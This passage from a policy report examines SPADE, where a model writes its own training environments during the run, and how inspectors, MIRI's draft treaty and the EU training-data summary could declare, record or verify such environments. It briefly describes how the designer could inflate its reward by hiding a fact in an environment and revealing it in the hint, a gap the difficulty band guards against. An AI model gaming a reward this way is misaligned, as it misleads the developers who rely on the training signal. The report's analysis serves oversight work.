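where R(e | h) is the solver's average reward over the 16 games with the hint, and R(e) is its average over the first 16 without it. As in PAIRED, the regret is close to zero if the environment is too easy or impossible, but SPADE doesn't need to train a second agent to measure it. A large regret suggests that the solver is capable of winning but hasn't yet worked out how.

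Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, this kind of training can settle only when hints no longer help in any environment. If a hint still helped somewhere, the designer could get more reward by producing only that environment, and the solver could then get more reward by learning to manage without the hint. The proof assumes that every hint lets the solver do as well as it could learn to do without one. Real hints are less reliable, and with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the measured regret was below zero for long stretches of training.

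In practice, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the solver wins without the hint. The designer gets this part in full if the win rate is 40–60%, and the amount falls steadily to zero at 15% and 85%. Negative regret counts as zero, and the published settings suggest that any regret above 0.15 gets the full 40%.

The table applies these settings to two environments from the largest run and one invented game. It assumes that the solver's win rate equals its average reward and stays the same over all four rounds.

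| Environment | Reward without hint | Reward with hint | Regret | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber task | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Audio task | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Invented game with a useless hint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The fiber task has the largest possible regret but earns the least, because the solver never won it unaided. Describing SPADE's reward only as "regret" would leave out the band, which accounts for the other 60%. The band also guards against a designer raising the regret by hiding an arbitrary fact in the environment and revealing it in the hint. If the solver almost never won without the hint, the designer would lose that 60%.

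### The documents and the memory

For the games, the designer draws on 10,000 mathematics documents and 5,000 science documents, including web pages, posts from physics forums and university textbooks. For tool use, it draws on 15,000 documents from a collection of code. A developer could list and hash all these documents before training.

The labels on the collections would be only a rough guide to the environments. The automatic filter used on the web pages let through some unrelated ones, including one about a family dispute over a car. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the finished games by subject, and it classed about 30% as mathematics, 20% as physics and 11% as medicine.

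The memory holds up to 200 earlier environments and records each one's regret and the skill it tested. The designer receives some of the high-regret ones and writes variations on them, which helps it keep pace with the solver. When the memory is full, the software removes the oldest entries. A developer could declare the memory's size and removal rule, but the contents depend on how the run goes.

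To find out what kept the environments varied, Liu and colleagues calculated a *Vendi score*, which estimates how many truly different items a collection contains. They measured how similar the environments' texts were to one another and computed

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the scaled table of similarities. A batch of 24 identical environments scores 1, and 24 with nothing in common would score 24. In SPADE's main run, the score divided by the number of environments was 0.68, or about 68 different environments in every 100. Without the documents it was 0.04. At one point, that version of the designer wrote 41 environments in a row about the same rotating maze. Removing the memory had almost no effect on variety (0.69).

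The run without documents would have been far easier to describe to an inspector, since "mazes with rotating obstacles" covers much of it. But its model scored 4.8 points lower on average, so a developer would have a reason to prefer the run with documents.

### Counting the environments in one run

The largest games run had 400 rounds of play, which the paper calls rollouts, with 24 environments in each. The designer replaced the set every four rollouts, so the run used 100 sets, or 2,400 environments, none of which existed when training began.

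A developer could calculate this figure from the settings before the run, but it would apparently be too low. Liu and colleagues count 3,310 different programs from the same run, 910 more than the settings imply, and do not explain the difference. The run stopped and resumed at least once, and some batches had more than 24 environments, which might account for the extra programs.

Listing the programs by name wouldn't work either. The designer is supposed to replace a placeholder name in its instructions with a descriptive one, but it left the placeholder in 58% of the programs, so about 1,900 entries in the inventory would have the same name. Hashes would distinguish them, since no two programs were identical.

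Each program is also a small generator, because its reset function takes a seed. If there were 2,400 environments, the solver played about 154,000 games without hints and 38,000 with them. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, one person would need about 2,650 hours to read all 3,310 programs, which is well over a year of full-time work. The reader could not start on the last set until the run was nearly over. As with Absolute Zero, the inventory would also need an entry for the designer's own task.

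### From step 0 to step 384

Liu and colleagues publish the full code of two games from this run. The first, from step 0, is based on the web page about the car. The player owes $12,000 on a car worth $6,000 and co-owns it with their grandfather. An aunt is threatening to take the car when the grandfather dies. The player can choose among seven actions, such as checking the loan documents or consulting a lawyer, and wins by becoming the sole owner.

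The designer's instructions required a goal that no single action could reach. In the published code, however, the player can win on the first turn by talking to the grandfather about transferring the title. This works whatever the terms of his will.

The second game, from step 384, is based on a physics problem about a gas. The player heats the gas at constant volume until its temperature triples, lets it expand at constant temperature until its volume triples, and cools it at constant pressure. The player then measures the total change in entropy, which is zero because the gas is back in its original state. Each command works only at the right stage. A player who finishes the cooling but runs out of turns before the measurement gets 0.7 instead of 1.

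This game does need four actions, and its partial credit is more carefully designed. But after each stage the program displays the commands available next, so a solver could win by following the menu without knowing any physics. Both programs are also about 370 lines long.

The changes are clearer across the whole run. Among the physics environments, the share that gave away the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. The average number of different reward levels per environment rose from 3.7 to 5.8. The share of environments in which the solver won 20–80% of its games rose from 16% to 31%. The instructions stayed the same throughout, so Liu and colleagues attribute these changes to the designer's training.

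The subjects hardly changed. A simple classifier scored 0.55 at telling early environments from late ones, where 0.5 is chance. An inspector who read the first few sets would therefore get a fair idea of the later subjects, but would underestimate how much the solver had to find out for itself in the later environments.

The published examples also suggest that some faulty environments get through. A language model judged 97–98% of the games to be well-posed, but the car game can end after one action. In a tool-use environment from step 392, the first instruction is to find all high-priority support tickets that are still new. The success condition is that exactly two such tickets exist, which is already true at the start, so any tool call would complete the instruction. The designer's instructions describe this mistake and label such an environment broken.

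More thorough checking can make a large difference. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes a system that writes tasks, environments and graders. Of its 350 initial candidate tasks, 57% were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repairs, the researchers kept 280 tasks, of which only 39% were hard. Many of the original tasks had seemed difficult only because something in them was wrong. SPADE's difficulty band should discourage environments that the solver always wins or always loses, but it can't detect a grader that rewards the wrong behaviour about half the time.

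### Results

Liu and colleagues trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series on the games. They compared SPADE with RLVE and with a fixed set of environments that the same starting model had written before training. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks: two mathematics competitions, a science test, a programming test, and four groups of puzzles from Reasoning Gym.

| Model size | Before training | Fixed set by the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
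|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Most of the improvement was on the puzzles. The 30B model gained an average of 13.2 points on the four Reasoning Gym groups but only 2.9 on the other four benchmarks, including about one point on each mathematics competition. SPADE leads RLVE at this size partly because RLVE lowered the model's two mathematics scores by about four points on average.

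Training on tool-use environments also helped. The 30B model's score rose from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of calling functions, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on the customer-service test τ²-bench. The largest gain was on ACEBench-Agent, from 62.0 to 75.9. Its tasks closely resemble the ones the designer writes, with a database, a set of tools and a goal that takes several calls. Liu and colleagues compared these results only with other systems' published scores, not with training on a fixed set of tool-use environments, so the results don't show whether writing new environments during training worked better than a fixed set would have.

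### Adaptation or sheer number

The comparison between SPADE and the fixed set at 30B doesn't isolate the effect of adapting environments to the learner. SPADE scored 6.9 points higher, but it also gave the model a steady supply of new environments, and probably more varied ones. Liu and colleagues measured the variety of one pool written in advance at 0.12, compared with 0.68 for SPADE.

The paper's other experiments help somewhat. Each row below gives the best score that a version of the 30B run reached at any point.

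| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Different reward for the designer | 55.9 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Environments written in advance by GPT-5.5, using documents | 53.0 |
| Untrained designer and no memory | 40.5 |
| Model before training | 50.2 |

The version with an untrained designer produced 4,929 environments, more than full SPADE, and they were just as varied (0.70). Yet its model ended up 9.7 points worse than before training. A large and varied supply of environments is therefore not enough to improve a model, and can apparently harm it if nothing adjusts the difficulty. This version lacked both the memory and the designer's training, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

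Results from the GPT-5.5 version suggest that a stronger writer cannot fully make up for a fixed set of environments. That version achieved about 35% of SPADE's gain, and its score peaked around step 175, while SPADE's best came at step 303. However, it differed from SPADE in writer and memory as well as timing.

The alternative designer reward favoured environments where the solver's results differed from its recent average for that skill. It replaced both the regret and the difficulty band, so the comparison doesn't show which of them accounts for the 2.4 points.

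A cleaner test would be to train a fresh copy of the starting model on the 3,310 environments from a finished SPADE run, which none of the reported runs does. If the copy did about as well as the model trained during that run, most of the benefit would come from the collection itself. A developer could run SPADE once, file the resulting programs as an inventory and train its real model on them. If the copy did much worse, the environments would have to fit the particular learner, and filing them in advance would make training less effective. Losses were fairly small in the experiments with frozen lists of bugs, but those bugs all came from existing programs, so the loss might be larger here.

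### TRACE: a few environments for known weaknesses

A model can also write environments to suit a learner without rewriting them throughout training. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, April 2026) first runs a model on a set of tasks and collects its successes and failures. A language model then compares the two groups and names abilities the first model seems to lack. The system keeps an ability only if its absence affects at least 10% of the failed attempts and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes.

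For each missing ability, another model writes one environment in which success requires that ability. The environment includes a generator that turns a seed into a customer, a database, a task and the correct result. In each environment, the system trains a small add-on to the model's weights. It then trains a component that chooses which add-on to use for each word.

For customer service, training on four environments raised a 30B model's score on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench from 32.9% to 48.2%. Training directly on the target tasks raised it to only 37.8%. For software repair, training on three environments raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 26% to 41%. A stronger 27B model improved less, from 68.0% to 73.2%.

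An inspector could read three or four environments in full. The developer could file each one before the model trains in it, but not at the start of the project, because the system has to observe the failures first. The subjects may still be fairly predictable. When Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times for customer service, three of the four abilities appeared every time and the fourth appeared eight times. The generators would still produce an unlimited number of instances, but an inspector could handle those much like RLVE's.

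### Explorer-Zero: new tasks in existing environments

In *Explorer-Zero*, published in October, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich and the chip company Qualcomm kept the environments fixed. (This is a different Liu from SPADE's.) They used three that people had built: a simulated household, a science laboratory and AppWorld, a set of imitation phone apps.

The proposer first explores an environment, then announces a task and carries it out. It marks each subtask it completes, and the software saves the state of the environment at that point. The solver starts from the same point as the proposer and sees only the task description. It earns 1 if it reaches the proposer's final state. Otherwise it earns the share of the saved subtasks that it completed, so it can learn from a failed attempt. For example, a solver that completes three of four subtasks but misses the final goal earns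 0.75.

This method raised a 30B model's success rate on AppWorld tasks from 25.2% to 59.7%, close to the 62.7% the model reached by training on tasks written by people. Without the subtasks, the model reached 45.8%. No experiment compares Explorer-Zero directly with SPADE, but the results suggest that a developer can get much of the benefit of self-play from environments the developer can name in advance.

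| | SPADE | TRACE | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the environments | The model in training | Another model | People |
| When they exist | During the run, in new sets every few rollouts | After the failure analysis, before training in them | Before the project |
| Number of environments | 3,310 in one games run | 3 or 4 for each target | 3 |
| What sets the tasks | The environment's code and a seed | The environment's code and a seed | The proposer, during training |
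| What decides success | Code that the model writes | Code that a model writes | A match with states that the proposer reached |

For Explorer-Zero, the inventory would show which apps the solver could use and what it could do in them, but not the goals. An AppWorld entry would be equally accurate whether the proposer had spent the whole run inventing shopping trips or payments between friends. The inventory would also lack the saved states that decide the reward, because they come from the proposer's own attempts.

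### Evidence from frontier developers

Several large companies have published research similar to SPADE, but it doesn't show that they train their main products this way. Amazon's AutoGym, by Noronha and colleagues, adjusts its tasks between rounds. It makes a kind of difficulty easier if the model succeeds less than 30% of the time, and harder if the model succeeds more than 80% of the time. One experiment produced 600 tasks in under ten hours, at a cost of about $100–200 per 50 tasks. But the paper reports only one training run, which lasted 500 steps and used an 8-billion-parameter model.

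Google DeepMind has tried something similar in three-dimensional virtual worlds, some of them generated by a model called Genie 3. Liu and colleagues report that the company's Gemini-based agent, SIMA 2, learned new skills from tasks and rewards set by other models. Unlike SPADE, this system uses separate models for setting tasks, acting, scoring and generating the world.

These projects, along with the work at Meta, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, suggest that the industry is interested in every part of the method. None of this work shows that a released frontier model learned from whole environments it wrote during the same training run. The largest model in the SPADE experiments had 30 billion parameters.

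The published research also does not show whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google use such a method for their flagship models, or what share of the training it would account for if they did. An inspector would have to ask each developer whether a model wrote any of the environments after training began, and whether the developer kept the code.

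## Rules that ask for advance declaration: a draft treaty and the EU training-data summary

No known law requires developers to disclose whether a model wrote its own training environments, but two texts come fairly close. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty under which developers would submit their training code before starting a large run. The European Union already requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but only by the time they release the model.

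Neither text separates tools from agents. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and the EU mainly wants to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. An inspector enforcing a tools-only rule could still borrow from both, but would have the same difficulty with environments that do not yet exist when the developer files.

### Article IV of the draft treaty

Article IV of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, limits training by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. A country must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 to an international agency before the run starts. Runs below 10^22 need no report or approval.

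The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total computation. The country must also give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data and keep a log of that access. If the access is inadequate, the agency can refuse the run. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer can go ahead, but the agency can extend this period by giving notice.

The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make to the training procedure during the run, and the developer reports each one when making it. While training continues, the agency can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights, and can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

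MIRI's researchers revised the text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) kept the three thresholds but made the reporting rules stricter.

| | Website version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supervised access | Included in the report, with supervised access |
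| Approval | Automatic after 30 days of silence, unless the agency extends the period | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the training facility |
| Training methods | No list of permitted methods | Only methods on an approved list |
| Sharing of information | None, unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the US and China |

The thresholds have not changed since. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, gives the same three figures for the current draft.

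The last row of the table could matter a good deal to developers, because inspectors can remember what they read, even though the paper's rules bar them from taking data or storage devices out of the facility. SPADE's instructions to its designer fill only a few pages, and a rival who had read them would know much of the method. Apollo Research's worry about secrets that fit in a few sentences therefore also applies to the treaty.

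Neither version asks for a list of environments, but the developers of several systems described so far would have to disclose the environments themselves, which is better than a list. RLVE's 400 environments are programs and therefore part of the training code, so an inspector would receive every generator and grader before the run. DeepSeek's 1,827 model-written environments also existed before the final model trained on them, so DeepSeek would have to submit them as code or open them to inspection as data.

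With SPADE, the report would contain everything except the environments. An inspector could probably still tell that the run is agentic training, because the instructions for games call for hidden information and a goal that takes several actions to reach. But the inspector could not see the games or the code that decides who wins them.

### Data, modification or output

How the treaty would treat the missing environments depends on whether they legally count as training data, modifications to the training procedure, or the output of code that the inspectors have already approved.

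*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives some support for calling environments data, since it uses high-quality reinforcement-learning environments as an example of data that advances AI capabilities. Scher is also the first author of the November 2025 draft, which requires the report to include "all training data". If this covers environments that the model will write later, a developer using SPADE could never file a complete report, and the rule would in effect ban the method.

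This strict interpretation would ban nearly all reinforcement learning, because a model learns from its own attempts, and those do not exist in advance either, even in a game of Wordle with a fixed list of words. Yet the draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play". It would be odd to set up an approval process for such runs and then require a document that no applicant could produce. "All training data" therefore probably means the data that exists when the developer files, but neither the definitions nor Article IV makes this clear.

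The treaty body could instead require a new filing for each new set of environments. SPADE's largest run used about 100 sets. Under the website version, if the agency let the full 30 days pass each time, the waiting alone would take more than eight years.

The clause on small changes looks more promising because it lets training continue while the developer reports what is new, but it covers changes to the training *procedure*. Liu and colleagues made two such changes while training the 4-billion-parameter model. They lowered the win rate at which the designer received its full difficulty reward from 40–60% to 20–40%, and they raised the maximum text length the model could handle from 32,768 to 49,152 tokens. A developer would have to get both changes approved beforehand and report them when they happened.

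Replacing the environments does not change the procedure, since the procedure itself calls for a new set every four rollouts. The inspectors would therefore hear about a new target win rate but not about 3,310 new programs. The treaty body could decide to count each program as a modification anyway. It would then have to approve a whole class of future environments in advance, and it is doubtful that a program with its own rules and grader is a "small" change. But the duty to report would be valuable, because SPADE's software deletes each set when it makes the next one. (By default it saves only the rejected candidates for inspection.)

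The third possibility, that the environments are the output of approved code, seems to fit the text best. The code and instructions stay the same throughout the run, and the inspectors have already seen a description of everything the developer does. Under this reading, the developer would not have to tell the inspectors anything more about the environments unless they asked.

Approving the code would be enough for RLVE's generators, each of which makes only one kind of problem. SPADE's designer can write almost any short program, and its weights change as it trains, so approving its code would tell inspectors much less about the environments it will produce. The power to request checkpoints would help somewhat, because inspectors could take one from the middle of the run and have it write sample environments for them to read.

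The approved list in the November 2025 draft is a blunter solution. Scher and colleagues include "data generation" among the methods developers use to create frontier models, so the treaty body could decide whether a model may write its own environments at all, without having to classify each one. If it left the technique off the list, no developer could use it in a run above the reporting threshold.

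### Whether the run would be large enough to report

All of this matters only if the run reaches 10^22 operations, and the published SPADE run comes nowhere near that. A rough estimate needs four numbers:

- **Plays.** With 2,400 environments, the solver played 192,000 games, counting those with and without hints.
- **Tokens.** Liu and colleagues do not give an average length, so assume 10,000 tokens per play.
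- **Parameters.** The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.
- **Operations.** Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more, for a total of eight.

The total is

192,000 × 10,000 × (3 × 10^9) × 8 ≈ 4.6 × 10^19

or roughly 5 × 10^19 operations. The developer could repeat the run more than 200 times before reaching the reporting line.

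The assumed length is the weakest part of the estimate, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. If every play filled the model's 32,768-token limit, the total would be 1.5 × 10^20. The formula also leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which might triple the figure at that length. Even then, the run would be about 20 times too small to report. Writing the environments takes very little computation by comparison.

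The table shows how much larger a run of this type would have to be. The last three rows are invented.

| Run | Active parameters | Plays | Tokens per play | Operations | Under Article IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE, as estimated | 3 billion | 192,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10^19 | No report |
| Larger model | 40 billion | 192,000 | 10,000 | 6 × 10^20 | No report |
| Larger model, more and longer plays | 40 billion | 1.92 million | 32,768 | 2 × 10^22 | Report and approval |
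| Ten times as many plays again | 40 billion | 19.2 million | 32,768 | 2 × 10^23 | Banned |

The draft treaty requires reports only for post-training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^23 operations, because it bans larger ones. A frontier developer might well reach that range with a method like SPADE, but most published research on generated environments falls below it. The largest RLVE run, for example, would have used about 4 × 10^21 operations even if its H100 processors had worked at their full rated speed for all 1,100 hours.

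The answer would be different if the computation used to produce the starting model also counted. If that model had been trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, its pre-training would have taken about 5 × 10^23 operations, at six operations per active parameter per token. That is far above the reporting line. But Scher and colleagues define post-training as a separate training run after pre-training, and they include any training of a model created before the agreement takes effect. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* has the same rule for existing models. A developer who applied SPADE to an existing Qwen model would therefore count only the SPADE run.

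This definition makes sense because a treaty can limit how much computation people add to existing models, though it cannot undo the computation already done. Scher and colleagues estimate that, by mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. But neither the definitions nor Article IV specifies whether to add up successive runs on the same model. The phrase "iterative self-play" suggests that the rounds of one SPADE run count together. A developer who finished the run, released the model and started again the next month could argue that this was a new run with its own allowance.

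A small amount of computation can also change a model's behaviour considerably. SPADE's tool-use run made the 30B model noticeably better at agentic tasks, and it was probably far below the reporting line too, although its settings differed from those of the games run. Scher and colleagues use computation as a proxy for capability because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. They also warn that a method that made much better use of fine-tuning could put the agreement at serious risk.

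Their draft lets the head of the technical body respond to such a method by changing the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the change needs approval from the council that governs the agreement. But a threshold low enough to cover SPADE would affect a great many people. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 processors, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At the same speed, the processors would perform SPADE's 5 × 10^19 in about 50 minutes. Real reinforcement learning uses processors less efficiently, but a small laboratory or a rich hobbyist could still do the run.

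The other response is Article VIII, which restricts research regardless of the size of the training run. It covers improvements to training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computation they need. The article might restrict inventing a better version of SPADE, even on a small model, but not using the published version to train one. An inspector enforcing a tools-only rule would care about both, because both could produce an agent.

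### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's rule avoids the problem of timing. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum information. Providers don't have to publish the summary until the model goes on the EU market, when every environment has already been written and a provider who kept copies could describe them all.

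The obligation began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers who continue to train a released model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

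The rule applies to all types of data from every stage of training, including post-training. This seems broad enough to include environments, but the template never mentions them. It has no field for the actions a model could take, the reward or the grader. It mentions reinforcement learning only twice, as an example of how AI feedback or human-generated data might enter training.

The section on synthetic data comes closest. A provider must disclose whether it used AI-generated data, and whether it was text, images, video, audio or something else. If the data came from a general-purpose model on the market, the provider must name the model and link to its summary, if one exists. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider gives some information about the model. This includes a general description of the model's training data if the provider knows what it was and either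 rights holders need the description or the provider could otherwise use the model to avoid disclosing data elsewhere in the template.

This would work fairly well for DeepSeek-V3.2. One model wrote the tasks and another learned from them, so DeepSeek would have to identify the model that wrote them. A provider that distilled specialist teachers into its model would also have to mention those teachers. Agent World Model's use of GPT-5 to judge attempts would probably count too, since the template gives AI feedback as an example.

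An honest provider that trained a model with SPADE should probably answer yes to the section's question, which is whether the provider or someone acting for it created AI-generated data to train the model. But the section is about training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model", which is narrower, so a provider could argue that it does not apply. SPADE's designer is not another model, because it shares its weights with the solver. The solver also does not learn directly from the designer's output, because it sees only the messages that an environment's code produces and never the code itself.

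Data from any other source would go in a final category, and the provider would have to describe it in words. RLVE's problems would probably go there, because people wrote the programs that generate them. The table compares what a developer could submit under Article IV, if the run were large enough, with the likely entries in the EU summary.

| System | Available before the run for Article IV | Likely place in the EU summary |
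|---|---|---|
| RLVE | All 400 environments and their graders | Other sources |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's general tasks | All 1,827 environments | Synthetic data, with information about the model that wrote it |
| Absolute Zero | Instructions, checking code and one example program | Synthetic data, if a model's own problems count |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Container images and instructions | Code as a dataset or online source, and bugs as synthetic data if they count |
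| SPADE | Instructions, documents and scoring code | Documents as datasets, and environments as synthetic data if they count |

An inspector looking for agents would learn little from even a careful EU summary. A provider might only need to describe SPADE's environments as "AI-generated text, written by our own model", which would also describe a set of practice essays. The European Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mixture of their data, and says the summary should be comprehensive without being technically detailed.

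The size estimates are just as coarse. A provider chooses one of three ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. On the assumption above, SPADE's plays came to about 1.9 billion tokens, and a run 5,000 times as long would still be in the same range. Providers can also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate. The template does not define this term, which could easily describe environments that change during training.

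Buying or downloading environments would not make them much more visible. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all public data of its type. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, that would be 300 billion tokens, far more than most collections of tasks contain. Smaller sets need only a general description. A general description would also be enough for environments bought privately, if the sale was not publicly known. For some licensed material, the provider only has to tick a box and give the type of content.

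The summary would be more informative for a modified model. When someone changes an existing model enough to become its new provider, the summary names the original model and covers only the added training. SPADE's 15,000 documents would then make up most of the public data, so the provider would probably have to name their sources, DCLM and MegaScience. Readers would learn where the documents used to create the games came from, but not that the model had played any games.

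The template is meant to let a publisher find out whether a developer might have used its articles, so these gaps are not really faults. A published summary also has to protect trade secrets, but a confidential report to an inspector could contain far more detail. The EU could adapt the template for a tools-only rule by adding questions about the actions a model could take, the longest task, the source of the reward, and whether a model wrote environments during training. A provider could answer all of these after the run without listing any environments.

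### Limits on AI-generated data

Rules could restrict the use of generated environments as well as require their declaration. Scher catalogues 28 ways to verify or support restrictions on AI research under an international agreement, but takes no position on which research the agreement should ban. One is to review training data for forbidden improvements. Scher expects such improvements to be hard to define and suggests possible limits on the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it, and the subjects it may cover.

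A limit on the amount would need a unit. If SPADE's 3,310 programs averaged 4,000 tokens each, they would total about 13 million tokens, such a small share of a modern language model's training data that even a 1% cap would never affect them. If the limit also counted the model's attempts, the total would rise to nearly 2 billion tokens, but the rule would then apply to RLVE too, because a model generates the attempts in any reinforcement learning.

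Counting environments makes more sense than counting tokens. But a useful cap might have to be very low, because TRACE needed only four environments for customer service. A cap of four would rule out nearly every other system covered here, including those that train a model only to give single answers.

Scher mentions a similar limit for preventing models from becoming able to automate AI research. An agreement might allow no more than 5% of training data to be computer code and require low scores on tests of that ability. SPADE's programs would make up less than 1% of the tokens in its games run, so the model would easily meet the 5% limit even though half of its job was to write software.

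Limiting which models may generate data would suit this problem better. An inspector could test a generator once, and any developer could then use it. SPADE's designer could not qualify this way, because the next update to its weights would replace the version the inspector had tested. The developer would have to use a fixed model instead. That model could write its environments before training, so the developer could list them. SPADE's comparison with environments that GPT-5.5 wrote in advance suggests that training might be substantially less effective under such a rule, although it does not isolate the rule's effect.

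The inspector would also need to confirm that the approved model wrote the data. Scher notes that inspectors could use AI-text detectors to enforce limits on synthetic data. A detector might show that some model wrote an environment, but it would be much less reliable at identifying which one. Methods for proving that a developer trained a model on particular data also need more research before inspectors can depend on them.

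A developer could easily write a limit on subjects into the designer's instructions. For tool use, SPADE already picks each environment's setting from ten kinds of application, so a developer could declare those ten and remove any that an inspector objected to. For games, the subject depends on the documents, and their labels are only a rough guide to it, so an inspector would want to check the finished environments too.

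Limits on training subjects could keep a model away from hacking or weapons, but they would be a poor way to separate tools from agents. A physics question with one numerical answer and SPADE's game about heating a gas belong to the same subject, but only the game requires a series of actions. A tools-only rule would therefore also have to limit the number of steps and the actions available.

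## Recording generated environments and replaying the run

A developer who cannot list a model's environments in advance can save each one as the model writes it. An inspector would then receive the list after the run, or in instalments during it, and could repeat parts of the training to check that the model used the saved environments. To do this, SPADE's software would only have to keep the programs it now deletes.

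A good record could also show that no environment is missing, which is hard to do with a list. If the record starts with the original model's weights, ends with the released model's weights, and ties every change in between to particular plays in saved environments, then an environment missing from it could not have changed the weights directly. The inspector would still have to check that the record was true, and most research on such checks is about training on fixed text.

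### What to save and how much space it takes

The table shows the estimated storage for SPADE's largest games run, assuming that a compressed program takes 5 kilobytes, a play has 10,000 tokens of 4 bytes each, and the developer saves the model once for each of the 100 sets of environments.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 2,400 × 5 kilobytes | 12 megabytes |
| Plays | 192,000 × 10,000 × 4 bytes | 7.7 gigabytes |
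| Model weights | 100 × 30 billion × 2 bytes | 6 terabytes |
| Optimizer state | 100 × 30 billion × 12 bytes | 36 terabytes |

The 3,310 programs that Liu and colleagues counted would take up 17 megabytes, small enough for an email attachment, and the plays would fit on a memory stick. The saved models take up far more space. To repeat a training step, an inspector needs the weights from just before it and the optimizer state. The optimizer state consists of running averages and a more precise copy of the weights, which the software uses to calculate each change.

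Even the saved models are affordable to store. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, price a two-terabyte drive at $90. At that price, all 42 terabytes would cost about $1,900. They estimate that storing the text a large model processes costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it. A developer could save the model less often, but an inspector would then have to repeat more of the training to reach a given step.

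For each environment and play, the record would also need to include the skill, document and earlier environments that the designer received, the hint, the random seeds, the solver's actions and the rewards.

### Linking the records with hashes

To make later editing detectable, a developer can link the records in a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it:

h_0 = H(start), h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ record_t)

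H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes one reward in record 40, h_40 and every later hash change.

A developer who holds the whole chain could still alter a record and recalculate everything after it, so the inspector has to receive hashes during the run. If SPADE's software sent the latest hash after each set of environments, it would send 100 hashes, or 3.2 kilobytes. Once the inspector had the 40th hash, records of the first 40 sets that were changed later would no longer match it.

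A related structure, the Merkle tree, lets a developer disclose one environment without the others. The software hashes the records, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until a single hash is left. With 3,310 environments, a developer could prove that a particular program belongs to the tree by supplying the program along with 12 hashes, which total 384 bytes. This would suit a developer who wants to limit how many trade secrets the inspector sees.

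### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how an inspector could use records of a training run. They define a *Proof-of-Training-Data* as any procedure by which a developer can convince an inspector that certain data produced a model's weights. In their version, the developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, and the inspector makes three checks:

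1. The inspector recalculates the random seed, which the developer must derive from the data. The seed is s = H(H(d_1) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand), where d_1 to d_a are the items of data, ∘ joins the hashes, and s_rand is a number that the developer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single item produces an entirely different order.
2. The inspector tests whether the model briefly memorised its data. The measure is the model's average error on text it has not trained on, minus its error on the item. This is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the item.
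3. The inspector repeats the training between some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and compares the results.

For the third check, let W_0 be the weights at the start of the segment, W the developer's weights at the end, and Ŵ the inspector's. The error is

‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W_0‖ + ‖W − W_0‖)

which is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved. If both moved by 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%.

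Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The first two checks took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training when the inspector used 1% of the data. Repeating segments takes additional computation, but it can reveal undeclared data, which the memorisation test cannot do because the inspector has no copy of that data.

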